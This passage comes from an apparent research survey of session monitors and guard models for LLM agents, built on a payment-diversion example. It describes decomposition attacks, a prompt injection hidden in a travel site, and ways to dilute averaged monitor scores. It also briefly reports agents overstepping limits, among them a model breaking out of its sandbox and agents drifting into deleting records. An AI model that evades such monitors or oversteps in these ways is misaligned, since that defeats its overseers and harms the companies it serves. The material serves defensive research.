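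These results come from a few conversations in one field, and the models are now old. They also measure how the assistants themselves behaved, not how a separate filter performed. The reasons for the errors will probably hold longer than the exact numbers. The 43-billion-parameter model refused 99.2% of the off-topic messages written by GPT-4, which were similar to its training examples, and 74.7% of those written by experts. The GPT-4 messages mostly changed the subject abruptly, while the experts' messages were closer to the conversation. In an example from Sreedhar and colleagues, a user who has just booked a flight to Miami asks the booking assistant for a book recommendation, which is easy to recognise as off topic. A question about the best beaches near Miami is harder to recognise. Nearly all the models also became easier to distract as conversations grew longer, a bad sign for agents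 that work through long sessions.

General models also struggle to stay within an assigned field when guided only by a prompt. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models in specific roles accept and refuse the right queries, and found that even the strongest were far from reliable. Reminding the models of their instructions substantially improved their refusals.

Topics are only one kind of operator rule. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tests guards on a wider range, using 543 conversations, each paired with a specialised policy that goes beyond the usual harm categories. The median policy has ten rules, and the guard must decide whether the agent broke any of them. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1 out of 100, although it averaged 72.1 on standard tests of harmful content. The general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1, and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter guard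 scored 73.1.

Llama Guard 3's low score seems to come mainly from its training. When Hoover and colleagues trained another small model on standard safety data, its score on the same test rose only from 26.7 to 33.3. Training on thousands of varied operator policies, with rules such as "Do not discuss religion" and "Do not give discounts", raised it to 75.4, even though none of the test rules appeared in the training set. A guard that recognises violence or hate speech well therefore won't necessarily be good at applying an operator's rule about discounts.

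Newer guards, such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), often accept the operator's policy as part of their input. But a guard may still fall back on the categories it learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) tests for this by giving guards policies that differ from the usual ones. When a policy forbade something that guards normally allow, the best version of the paper's own guard missed 43% of the violations. When a policy allowed something that guards normally forbid, the same version wrongly flagged 28% of the allowed content. An operator who denies an ordinary business topic is forbidding something guards normally allow, which is the case where this guard did worse.

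The most recent results are better. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter guard on AdaptiveSafety, a test of operator-written policies. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, more than Bedrock's limit of 30 topics, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly judged whether a conversation broke the policy 88.4% of the time and identified the exact set of broken rules 77.2% of the time. The guard's developers produced these figures themselves, and accuracy on a mixed test set doesn't show how many harmless messages the guard would block in normal use. Because results vary this much across tests, an operator can't assume that a new topic works without testing it on the company's own messages.

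These tests all measure whether a guard applies a rule correctly to a text, not how well a topic rule detects a harmful goal. In the payment example, a guard that applied the rule perfectly would still allow the theft.

### Where topic rules are useful

Topic rules work best when the operator wants to avoid the subject itself, because the guard can apply the rule without inferring anyone's goal. If a bank doesn't want its assistant to give investment advice, a reply that recommends a share is a problem whatever the customer intended. Hoover and colleagues mention that Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. No standard harm category covers refund offers, but a company can describe them in a sentence and block them.

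Limiting an agent's scope can also reduce risk indirectly. A payment agent that refuses everything outside accounts payable gives a dishonest user fewer ways to misuse it. But the agent still needs tools for changing bank details and sending money, and the user can still reach those tools through it.

The most useful setting for detecting unwanted goals is probably "NONE", which reports detections without blocking anything. The company in the payment example could define a topic called "Supplier bank details" with this setting and send the detections to a session monitor. Turns 2 and 3 would then produce detections, and the monitor could check more closely if the agent was about to pay the same supplier later in the session. The check is fairly quick. A sample response in AWS's documentation shows a guardrail taking 240 milliseconds. The honest clerk's session would produce the same detections,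 but the clerk would notice only if the monitor held the payment.

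## What it means for a session to pursue an unwanted goal

A session monitor looks for an outcome, whereas an operator can specify a message filter or topic rule by describing a kind of text. The same outcome can be theft in one session and routine business in another, so a definition of an unwanted goal has to cover both what the session is working toward and who has authorised it.

### The definition

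Let $A_t$ be the set of outcomes that the people entitled to direct the agent have authorised by position $t$ in the trace. A session is pursuing an unwanted goal at $t$ if it is working toward an outcome $h$ that is not in $A_t$.

A session is working toward an outcome when the agent's steps fit together as a way of bringing it about, whether or not anyone intends that outcome. A dishonest user intends it, as does a stranger who plants an instruction in an invoice, but an agent that overreaches may be working toward a result that no person wants. The definition makes no claim about what the model wants, if it wants anything.

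A user can give an agent only the authority they have themselves. The company lets its clerks pay genuine bills, so a clerk can authorise the agent to do only that. In the harmful version of the payment example, the user asks for every step, but the outcome is still unauthorised because no employee may send the company's money to themselves.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the question of authority into four properties. Task alignment means the agent pursues an authorised objective, and action alignment means each action serves that objective. Source authorisation means the agent's instructions come from an authenticated source, and data isolation means information stays within permission boundaries. The payment thief is a logged-in employee, and every action serves the stated request. The theft still violates task alignment if the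 company's standing instructions limit the agent to genuine bills.

Text that the agent reads during the session cannot add to $A_t$. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls it "authority confusion" when an agent treats such text as sufficient reason to act. For example, an email address can be valid and appear in a document the agent is working on, but still belong to someone who should not receive the file.

The boundary of $A_t$ is often unclear, because no instruction lists everything it permits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark on this problem, includes instructions that state an outcome but leave its extent or stopping point unclear. For example, "Clean up the supplier list" might or might not permit the agent to delete suppliers. An agent can also cause an unauthorised outcome while doing an authorised task, as when OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox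 to publish its results.

### What an unwanted goal is not

Four other things can look like an unwanted goal, or occur alongside one:

| Case | Example with the payment agent | Why it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | An auditor asks how thieves divert payments | The session discusses theft but is not working toward one |
| Harmful sentence | An employee types an insult about a supplier while asking for an invoice | The words are abusive, but the task is authorised |
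| Accident | The payment system times out, the agent tries again, and the supplier receives the money twice | No step was aimed at a second payment |
| Failed task | The agent cannot find the invoice and pays nothing | The goal was authorised, and the agent did not reach it |

Accidents are the hardest of these to separate from overreach. Paying one invoice twice because of a timeout is an accident, but if the agent decides to pay the supplier's other invoices as well, it is working toward an outcome nobody approved.

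*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents under ordinary conditions by which of five constraints the agent broke. An agent breaks the goal constraint if it books a hotel when the user only asked for a comparison. It breaks the procedural constraint if it makes a requested transfer without first confirming the recipient. The other three constraints concern getting external facts right, staying within the abilities of the available tools, and keeping track of what has already happened. Only breaking the goal constraint counts as pursuing an unwanted goal in the sense used here. The other failures are mistakes in pursuing a goal the user authorised, although they can cause just as much damage.

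### The harm window

A monitor that finds an unwanted goal after the money has left is of limited use, so the definition also needs a time. Pramod and colleagues mark three points in a harmful trace:

- **Evidence onset ($E$):** the first point at which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- **Goal onset ($O$):** the first agent message that commits to the harmful goal $h$ itself.
- **Execution onset ($O_{\text{exec}}$):** the first tool call at or after $O$, or $O$ itself if no tool call follows.

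These points always satisfy $E \leq O \leq O_{\text{exec}}$, and the harm window runs from the first to the last:

$$W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$$

All three points are on the agent's side of the trace, because a request does no harm until the agent acts on it. In one of the benchmark's traces, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, a user leads the agent through an attack on a company's staff. At message 14, the agent drafts an email to trick employees into giving up their passwords. A draft harms nobody, so message 14 isn't $E$. At message 25, the agent commits to sending the email, so $E = 25$. It then collects the passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67, it announces that it will send stolen financial data to the attacker, and message 68 contains the tool call that does so. The window is therefore $[25, 68]$.

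In the payment example, suppose each turn with a tool has four messages (the request, the agent's announcement, the tool call and the result) and each other turn has two. The session then has 20 messages.

| Messages | What happens | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The agent lists the large unpaid invoices and explains how to change bank details | |
| 7 | The user supplies their own account number | |
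| 8 | The agent announces that it will overwrite the supplier's number | $E$ |
| 9–16 | The agent changes the record, drafts the letter and marks the invoice urgent | |
| 17 | The user asks for the payment | |
| 18 | The agent announces that it will release the payment | $O$ |
| 19 | The agent calls the payment tool | $O_{\text{exec}}$ |
| 20 | The payment system confirms the transfer | |

The harm window is $[8, 19]$. A first flag at message 2 is too early because the agent has agreed only to list some invoices, and a monitor that stopped sessions on that evidence would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. A first flag at message 20 is too late because the money has gone. A flag at message 19 still counts because Pramod and colleagues assume that the monitor can stop the session before the tool call runs.

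The position of $E$ depends on judgement. The benchmark's labelling instructions require an action that has itself "caused damage, unauthorized access, or an irreversible bad outcome". Falsifying a supplier's record counts as damage, so $E$ is at message 8 here. But the company could still correct the record before paying, so a stricter reader might put $E$ at message 18, which would shrink the window to two messages. Claude Opus 5 labelled the decomposition traces. When a model from OpenAI independently labelled 40 of them, it chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all.

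A session can pursue a harmful goal without taking any harmful step. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition traces that the benchmark counts as harmful. These traces have no evidence onset, so Pramod and colleagues exclude them when measuring timing.

Every flag inside the window also counts equally. In the password example, a flag at message 67 would count as much as one at message 25, although by message 67 the attacker would have been reading employees' passwords for some time. The delay matters less in the payment example, because the company loses nothing until message 19. The length of the window also differs by type of attack. The median is 10 messages for decomposition but two for prompt injection, where the agent usually acts on the planted instruction as soon as it reads it, so that $E = O$.

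### From actions to a goal

The harm window assumes that someone already knows what the session's goal is. A monitor has to infer this from the trace, and the inference has four premises:

1. The agent took the steps that the trace records.
2. Together, those steps will bring about an outcome $h$ if they succeed.
3. The outcome $h$ explains the choice and order of the steps better than any other outcome does.
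4. Nobody entitled to authorise $h$ has done so.

If all four are true, the session is pursuing an unwanted goal.

The first premise is usually true as long as the monitor reads the full log. To check the second, the monitor needs some knowledge of the tools. In the payment example, it has to know that the payment system sends money to whatever account is in the supplier's record.

The third premise rules out coincidence. A clerk might change one supplier's details and pay another supplier's bill in the same session because both jobs were due that day. In the payment example, however, all the later steps concern one supplier from the list of large unpaid invoices, and each makes sense as preparation for paying that supplier's invoice into the new account.

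The honest clerk's session also satisfies these three premises, because the clerk is trying to pay a large invoice into a new account. Only the fourth premise distinguishes the clerk from the thief, and it concerns something that may not appear in the trace.

### Why the trace alone cannot settle the goal

This is the main objection to inferring goals from traces. The payment example and its harmless twin leave the same trace, so the most a monitor can do is estimate how likely the harmful one is. Bayes' theorem gives the odds for a trace $\tau$:

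$$\frac{P(\text{theft} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{honest} \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{theft})}{P(\tau \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{theft})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 sessions that change a supplier's bank details is a theft. Suppose a trace like this one is also 20 times as likely in a theft as in an honest session, because honest clerks seldom begin by looking for large unpaid invoices. The trace then raises the odds of theft from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. That may justify a phone call, but it is far from showing that the user is a thief.

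Siu and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They define the context of an action at step $t$ as

$$C_t = (p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, \mathbf{M}_t, E_t, \mathbf{S}_{\text{auth},t}, G)$$

where $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and results, and $\mathbf{M}_t$ is the agent's memory. $E_t$ is the state of the outside systems (not the evidence onset), $\mathbf{S}_{\text{auth},t}$ is the set of authenticated sources, and $G$ describes who may access what. An instruction to delete a particular file can be routine cleanup in one context and an attack in another, even if the wording is identical. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, and that a defence which ignores part of the context cannot distinguish such cases, however sophisticated it is.

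The payment twins are particularly difficult even for this framework, because the prompt, the history, the user's login and the permissions can all be the same in both sessions. The difference is who owns the bank account. The company's systems don't contain that fact, so it belongs in $E_t$ only if the "outside systems" include the bank's own records.

Traces are still useful despite this objection. Many harmful sessions produce traces that no harmless session plausibly would, because the user states the purpose or because few honest tasks require the same steps. It is hard to think of an ordinary office job that involves collecting colleagues' passwords and sending financial data to an outside address. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how often harmful sessions resemble honest work, and a patient attacker can try to make them look similar.

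### Authorisation records and outside confirmation

The natural solution is to give the safeguard evidence from outside the trace. An authorisation record could show that a second employee had checked and approved a new account number for this supplier. A phone call to the supplier could also confirm the change. Either would be direct evidence for the fourth premise, which the monitor could otherwise only estimate.

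A record can help check a person's claims only if that person could not have written it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* includes forged policies and approvals that change which actions the agent treats as permitted. Evidence of where a document came from can expose the forgery. For the payment agent, an approval pasted into the chat should therefore count for little, and for much less than one retrieved from a system the user cannot edit.

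Even genuine records have a limit, which Bhatia and Neuman (2026) describe in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. They ask separately whether an action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. Software can answer the first question with a yes or no, for example by comparing a payment with a spending limit. The second has no definite answer, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and later feedback depends partly on how things turned out. Bhatia and Neuman criticise the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google that cryptographically ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. The standard can bind the amount, merchant and time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but cryptography cannot establish that a purchase fits them.

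One good reason to define an unwanted goal by authorisation instead of intention is that someone can look up whether a manager approved an account number, but not what the manager hoped would happen. When the approval is vague, however, someone still has to interpret it.

Checking can also harm the user. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat, and a security monitor then correctly stops the session because the letting agency's agent demands too much personal data. The user loses the deposit and never gets to decide whether to accept the demand. Bhatia and Neuman argue that how much confidence an action requires should depend mainly on whether it can be reversed. On that view, the payment agent could change the supplier's record on fairly weak evidence but should wait for confirmation before sending the money.

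### Hard cases

In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The trace may look just like a real attack, with the agent searching for passwords and entering restricted systems. The definition correctly classifies such a session as having no unwanted goal, because the owner has authorised the outcome. It also correctly identifies an unwanted goal if the permission covers only a test server and the agent moves on to the payroll system. But a user who writes "I am authorised to test this" has not shown that the owner agreed, so the monitor needs the written scope of the test.

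A user may also make a harmful request that the agent refuses. The user then has an unwanted goal, but the session is not working toward it. To test this distinction, Pramod and colleagues took harmful traces, cut them at different points and ended each one with a refusal. If the agent refuses at $E$, it has done nothing harmful, and they count any flag as a false positive. If it refuses later, they count a flag between $E$ and the refusal as valid. The second rule makes sense for the payment agent. If it changes the account number at turn 3 and refuses to pay at turn 6, the false record remains, and the next clerk who pays that supplier will send the money to the thief. An operator may also want to know about a user whose harmful request failed, but that is a judgement about the user rather than the session.

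Another difficult case is a user who changes the task midway. If the clerk says at turn 5 to pay a different supplier first, a monitor that compares every action with the opening request will detect a departure from it. $A_t$ depends on $t$ because the monitor has to compare the agent's actions with the current task, including only changes the user was entitled to make.

Keeping track of the current task is difficult for agents too. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the user withdraws or replaces requirements partway through. Agents often left deleted goals out of the final answer, but a common error in tests of tool calls was to put a replacement value in the wrong field. A payment agent that made this error might pair the new supplier's name with the old supplier's amount. That would be a mistake in carrying out an authorised goal, but in the trace it could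 look like an attempt to divert money.

### Drift and risk without an attacker

An agent can also leave its task gradually. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. A payment agent might begin by matching invoices to orders, then correct misspelled supplier names, then merge apparent duplicate suppliers, and finally delete suppliers it considers inactive. Each step is a small extension of the one before. By the definition above, the session acquires an unwanted goal when the agent starts working toward a result that the clerk's request doesn't cover. That may happen at the merging or at the deletion. The harm window opens at the first step that does damage, so drift can begin well before $E$.

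*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes the Intent Drift Score. The paper defines intent drift as the gradual divergence of a whole conversation from what the user wanted, even when the individual steps appear correct. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, and software can update it as the conversation proceeds. Across dialogue and planning benchmarks, its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82. It also identified drift earlier than measures based on word overlap or graphs.

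The score is "prefix-monotone", meaning it moves in only one direction as the trace gets longer. If it can only rise, an agent that strays from its task and then returns will keep a high score. *Drift No More?* (2025) suggests this could matter because it models drift as a random process that settles around a stable level instead of growing without limit. The Intent Drift Score also measures distance from the user's intention, not harm. A tutoring session that wanders into football results could score high. The payment thief should score low because they get what they asked for at every turn.

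Wang and colleagues' HINTBench deals more directly with harm. It covers what they call intrinsic risk, where the agent's own failures make the session unsafe even though the user is honest, the tools work as described and nobody has planted an instruction. It includes only failures that could have serious or irreversible consequences, such as a mistaken payment or a privacy breach, and excludes ordinary bugs.

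The benchmark has 596 traces, with an average of 24 steps. Wang and colleagues generated 536 of them by writing safe sessions with a language model, then inserting one to three failures into some. They kept only traces that all three human annotators accepted. The other 60 are reconstructions based on safety audits of office agents. The main results cover the generated traces and compare models with people trained on the annotation rules. All scores are forms of F1.

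| Task | Best model | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the session is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps and name the broken constraint | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find the risky steps and choose among twelve detailed types | 36.7 | 73.2 |

Models often detected that something had gone wrong but couldn't identify where or why, even though a location within three steps of the right one counted as correct. This matters for the harm window, since a monitor that can't locate the failure is unlikely to flag it in time. In a further test, the models were given unsafe sessions only up to the first risky action, mixed with an equal number of safe fragments. The best score was 64.4, and the models tended to label unsafe fragments as safe. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. The tested models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

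Specialised guard models did much worse. The best, ShieldAgent, scored 53.2 on deciding whether a session was unsafe. Because 400 of the 536 sessions were unsafe, a guard that always answered "unsafe" would have scored about 43. Qwen3Guard scored 21.6 because it labelled nearly every unsafe session safe. Wang and colleagues used each guard with its original instructions, so these results show that existing guards transfer poorly to the task, but don't show how well they could do after training for it.

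## How session monitors work

A session monitor is usually a language model that reads a trace and returns a score for how suspicious the trace is. Designs differ in which messages the monitor reads, when it returns a score, and what the score measures. These choices determine which unwanted goals the monitor can detect, how early it can detect them, and how much it costs to run.

### View, cadence and score

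Pramod and colleagues define a monitor $M$ by three components:

- **View**, $V_M(\tau)$: the part of the trace that the monitor sees. This could be the latest message, the user's messages only, or everything so far.
- **Cadence**, $C_M(\tau)$: the positions in the trace at which the monitor makes a judgement, such as every message or only the agent's messages.
- **Score**, $f_M$: the function that produces a suspicion score $\sigma_t$ at each of those positions.

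The monitor's first flag comes at the earliest judged position where the score reaches the threshold $\theta$:

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C_M(\tau) : \sigma_t \geq \theta\}$$

In a 20-message version of the payment example, the user supplies the account number at message 7 and the agent calls the payment tool at message 19. To a monitor that receives only the latest message, the payment at message 19 looks routine. A monitor that receives all the user's messages can connect the payment with the new account number, but it can't determine whether the agent made the change or refused.

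A monitor can raise a flag only when it runs. If it evaluates only the user's messages, it can flag message 7, message 17, or the user's requests in between for a letter and an urgency flag. The harm window opens at message 8, so a flag at message 7 counts as early even though the monitor has detected the right thing. A monitor that runs once, after the session ends, can't stop the payment.

Two monitors that see the same content and run about equally often can still score different things. One might score whether the user's requests add up to something harmful, and another whether the agent's current action is harmful given the history. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that scored the requests, and it performed close to chance on prompt injection. When they changed it to score the agent's action, the AUC rose to 0.985.

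The score can also rate either the current step or what may follow it. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, explains why this choice is hard when labelling training data. Labelling every step of a malicious session as harmful doesn't show when a detector should intervene, but labelling preparatory steps as harmless understates the risk. The paper labels a step as harmful only if it carries out an attack or is harmful in itself, and separately tests lookahead labels, which take later harmful steps into account. In the payment example, listing the large unpaid invoices would be harmless under the current-step label, but a lookahead label could count it as risky.

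Some monitors score each turn separately and then combine the results, which can hide the evidence. Suppose a monitor gives the six turns of the payment example scores of 2, 3, 7, 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, an average of 4.5. If the thief adds ten harmless requests that score 1 each, the average falls to 2.3. The highest score is still 8, but a monitor that uses only the highest score can't add up several weak signs. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system called THRD that combines each turn's risk with the history and the reply, and gives older turns less weight. It also cites an analysis concluding that averaging per-turn risks is inadequate by construction. The paper's own system runs three separate checks before the main model, on intent, context and consistency, and any one of them can block the turn. A fourth check reads the reply.

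### Rereading the growing conversation

The simplest way to detect a decomposed goal is to reread the conversation each time it grows. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*. Their sequential monitor works roughly as follows:

1. The user sends a request.
2. The monitor reads that request together with all the earlier ones, in order.
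3. It estimates how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful goal.
4. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the monitor flags the session. Otherwise the session continues, and the monitor repeats the process with the next request.

In the payment example, the monitor has its first real evidence at turn 3, three turns before the payment.

To test such monitors, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called DecomposedHarm. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, an existing agent benchmark, and split each into requests that look harmless. People then checked the results. The agent portion of the dataset has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. In each harmful sequence, a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, and a flag at or before that request counts as a success. A monitor therefore gets full credit for flagging a harmful sequence at its first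 request, when there may be little evidence. The harmless sequences discourage this only if their openings look similar to those of the harmful ones.

According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that inserting random harmless requests between the harmful ones made the goal harder to recognise, and that sequential monitors remained effective even when they used cheap models.

Pramod and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' prompts on full agent traces with Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. They gave the monitor the messages from the user and the tools but not the agent's own. With a plain prompt that contained no examples, the monitor caught 94.4% of the harmful decompositions at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.945 to 0.958, even though such reasoning can make the monitor's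 output ten to a hundred times longer.

### Finding the reply that completes the harm

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that any monitor that reads only the user's requests is limited because it can't tell how much help the user has received. The same series of chemistry questions could be safe if the model answers in general terms, but dangerous if it supplies the missing technical details. A monitor that sees only the questions has to treat both conversations the same way.

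TurnGate is a monitor that checks each reply before the user sees it. After the main model writes a candidate reply, TurnGate reads it along with the earlier conversation and the latest question, then either passes the reply or replaces it with a refusal. In tests of TurnGate, a refusal ended the conversation.

TurnGate looks for the turn at which the user would first have everything needed for the harmful goal. Let $x_t$ be what TurnGate sees at turn $t$, and let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equal 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn is

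$$c = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

or infinity if the conversation never becomes sufficient. Before turn $c$, the user still lacks something essential. After turn $c$, a block is too late because the user already has the information.

Shen and colleagues treat the choice of when to block as a stopping problem. If TurnGate blocks at turn $b$, the outcome earns a reward or a penalty:

| Conversation | When TurnGate blocks | Result |
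|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Penalty for a false positive |
| Harmful | At the closure turn ($b = c$) | Reward |
| Harmful | After the closure turn, or never | Penalty for a miss |
| Harmful | Before the closure turn ($b < c$) | Penalty that shrinks as $b$ approaches $c$ |

The penalty for an early block is multiplied by $1 - \phi$, where $\phi$ measures how much useful conversation took place before the block. One version sets $\phi = b/c$, where $b$ is the turn at which the monitor blocks and $c$ is the closure turn. If TurnGate blocks at turn 3 and the closure turn is 6, then $\phi = 0.5$ and the penalty is halved. A stricter version squares the ratio, so the same block receives three quarters of the full penalty.

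This training requires conversations with known closure turns. Shen and colleagues generated them with an automated attacker that pursues a harmful objective through a series of questions. After each reply, an evaluator judges whether the attacker now has enough information. If a reply is unhelpful, the attacker goes back and tries another line of questioning. The search stops at the first reply judged sufficient, which is labeled the closure turn, so the accuracy of the labels depends on the evaluator.

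The dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity. It has 400 harmful objectives and 400 harmless ones that use similar technical vocabulary, with 20 conversations for each, or 16,000 in total. Without the similar vocabulary, a monitor could do well by flagging anything that mentions, say, explosives. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the turn labels, then trained it with rewards for good timing. They report that TurnGate detected harmful intent substantially better than existing methods while refusing few harmless conversations, and that it also worked on other subjects, attack methods and target models.

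In these conversations, the harm consists of information. An agent can also do harm through a tool call, so a similar monitor would have to check each call before it runs. In the payment example, the closure turn would be turn 6, when the agent is about to send the money. A block at turn 3 would be early under Shen and colleagues' scheme but could be on time under Pramod and colleagues' harm window. An operator who wants to stop the session at turn 3 would need to train the monitor toward a different target.

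### Judging a complete trace

Some systems judge the trace as a whole and try to explain what went wrong. *AgentDoG* treats a trace as a list of steps $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, each consisting of an action and what the agent observes afterwards. It defines the trace as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe:

$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \exists i : \mathrm{Unsafe}(t_i)$$

A trace can therefore be unsafe even if its final reply looks harmless. But the definition doesn't fit the payment example well, because each step is acceptable by itself. The model can still label the payment unsafe based on the earlier steps, but the definition doesn't directly require it to consider what outcome the steps lead toward.

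AgentDoG also labels each unsafe trace with one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of harm. For the theft, reasonable labels would be a malicious user instruction, an unconfirmed or over-privileged action, and financial harm. If an instruction planted in an invoice had caused the same payment, only the source label would change. That label helps an operator decide whether to investigate the employee or the invoice.

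The training data came from more than 100,000 generated traces. For each trace, software chose a source, a failure mode and a harm, and a planning model designed a task in which they could occur. Other models then wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tool results. About 52% of the traces passed quality checks and were kept.

AgentDoG's test set, ATBench, has 500 traces that average about nine turns and use tools absent from the training data. Four language models labelled each trace as safe or unsafe and disagreed on 227. People reviewed all 227 and a sample of the rest. The disagreement on nearly half the traces suggests that many sessions have no obvious label, even with the complete record.

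In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG on ATBench. It classified 82.5% of the traces correctly and caught 73.7% of the unsafe ones. A newer version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), comes in sizes from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and needed only about 1,000 selected training examples. It can also run during a session, auditing the trace before the agent delivers its final response. This timing suits harmful text better than harmful actions, because the payment agent will already have released the money by the time it is ready to report the payment. To prevent the payment, the monitor would have to flag the session at the end of an earlier turn.

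These test traces are short. The larger ATBench used for AgentDoG 1.5 has an average of about 4,000 tokens per trace, while real sessions can be far longer. In a long trace, the evidence may consist of a few steps among hundreds, or of an early step that matters only much later. *TRACE* (short for Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression) deals with this problem by using two models:

1. The compressor reads the whole trace, followed by 16 special tokens that training has tuned to pick up signs of risk. Each token can draw on any part of the trace.
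2. The model's internal values at those 16 positions become a compact record of the evidence. The record consists of numbers, not words.
3. The reader receives the original trace and the compact record, and estimates the probability that the trace is unsafe.

The reader still needs the original trace because compression loses detail. In the payment example, the record might keep the link between a changed account and a later payment but omit the account number.

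On ASSEBench, a set of labelled agent traces, TRACE caught 87.2% of unsafe traces when both of its parts used Qwen3-8B. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning caught 64.5%, and MAGE, which keeps a running memory of the session, caught 80.9%. The gap between TRACE and MAGE was larger on LongSafety, a test with long contexts. As the context grew, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%.

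The likely reason is that MAGE has to select what to store before it is clear what will matter, so it may overwrite an early clue. TRACE has the advantage of processing the whole trace before it judges anything, but this makes it better suited to reviewing finished sessions than to stopping one in progress, unless the operator runs it repeatedly on the unfinished trace.

### Forecasting risk before a session ends

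A monitor could instead estimate from an unfinished trace whether the session will turn out to be unsafe. Li and colleagues built a system to do this, which they call TRACES. After step $t$, it estimates

$$q_t = P(y = \text{unsafe} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ describe the steps so far and $y$ is the label of the whole session. The system works as follows:

1. A separate language model, the observer, reads each step. TRACES uses the observer's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading. It doesn't need access to the agent's own internals.
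2. TRACES compares these numbers with a small bank of patterns learned in training. One version has eight patterns.
3. A small network combines the results with how they have changed since the previous step, and updates its running estimate of the risk.
4. If $q_t$ exceeds a threshold, TRACES issues a warning.

The training data has labels for whole traces but not for individual steps. For safe traces, training pushes the score down at every step. For unsafe traces, it pushes the score up weakly at first and more strongly later, because the early steps may contain no evidence. Training also rewards higher scores at later steps than at earlier ones. This assumes that evidence accumulates, which seems reasonable for most unsafe sessions but not for one where the damage happens at the start.

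A cruder method is to label every step of an unsafe trace as unsafe. When Li and colleagues tried this on ATBench, the system warned before the end of 86.9% of unsafe traces, but only 56.6% of its early alerts were right. With the gradual method, it warned early on 41.4% of unsafe traces, and 75.9% of its early alerts were right. About half the traces were unsafe, so the cruder method's early alerts were only a little more accurate than random ones.

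By the end of the trace, the same gradual version had flagged 91.9% of the unsafe cases. It therefore flagged more than half of the unsafe sessions too late to interrupt them. Its scores still separated safe from unsafe traces better than other systems' scores did before the traces finished. On a measure of this separation, where 50 is guessing, it scored 77.9 and the 8-billion-parameter AgentDoG scored 62.9.

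In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent collects information about potential customers, records personal details in a database and uses account credentials for increasingly sensitive operations. It then creates a checkout session without asking for confirmation. TRACES's risk score rose sharply at step 6, before the checkout, while AgentDoG's score rose only near the end.

In the learned pattern most strongly associated with unsafe traces, a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent carries on with its task anyway. Of the steps that best matched this pattern, 96.7% came from unsafe traces. The pattern describes careless work more than malicious intent, so TRACES might do better with overreach than with the payment thief, whose tools all work correctly. The association may depend partly on the test traces, which language models generated to contain planned failures.

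A warning is more useful if it shows a reviewer which earlier turns matter. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) gives a language model instructions for finding these turns in a conversation known to be harmful. A turn counts if the user later reuses or combines its information to complete the harmful goal; looking risky isn't enough. In the payment example, this would select the list of unpaid invoices and the change of account number, but probably not the confirmation letter.

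### Comparing the agent's actions with the user's task

The monitors described so far look for signs that a session is harmful. Others check whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one such monitor from Meta, AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has adopted a different goal.

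In one example, a user asks an agent to plan a beach trip. The agent visits a travel site that contains a hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. A small classifier, PromptGuard 2, first scans the page for typical attack phrases. If the classifier misses the instruction, the agent may start to summarise the chat history. AlignmentCheck can detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and halt the agent before it sends anything.

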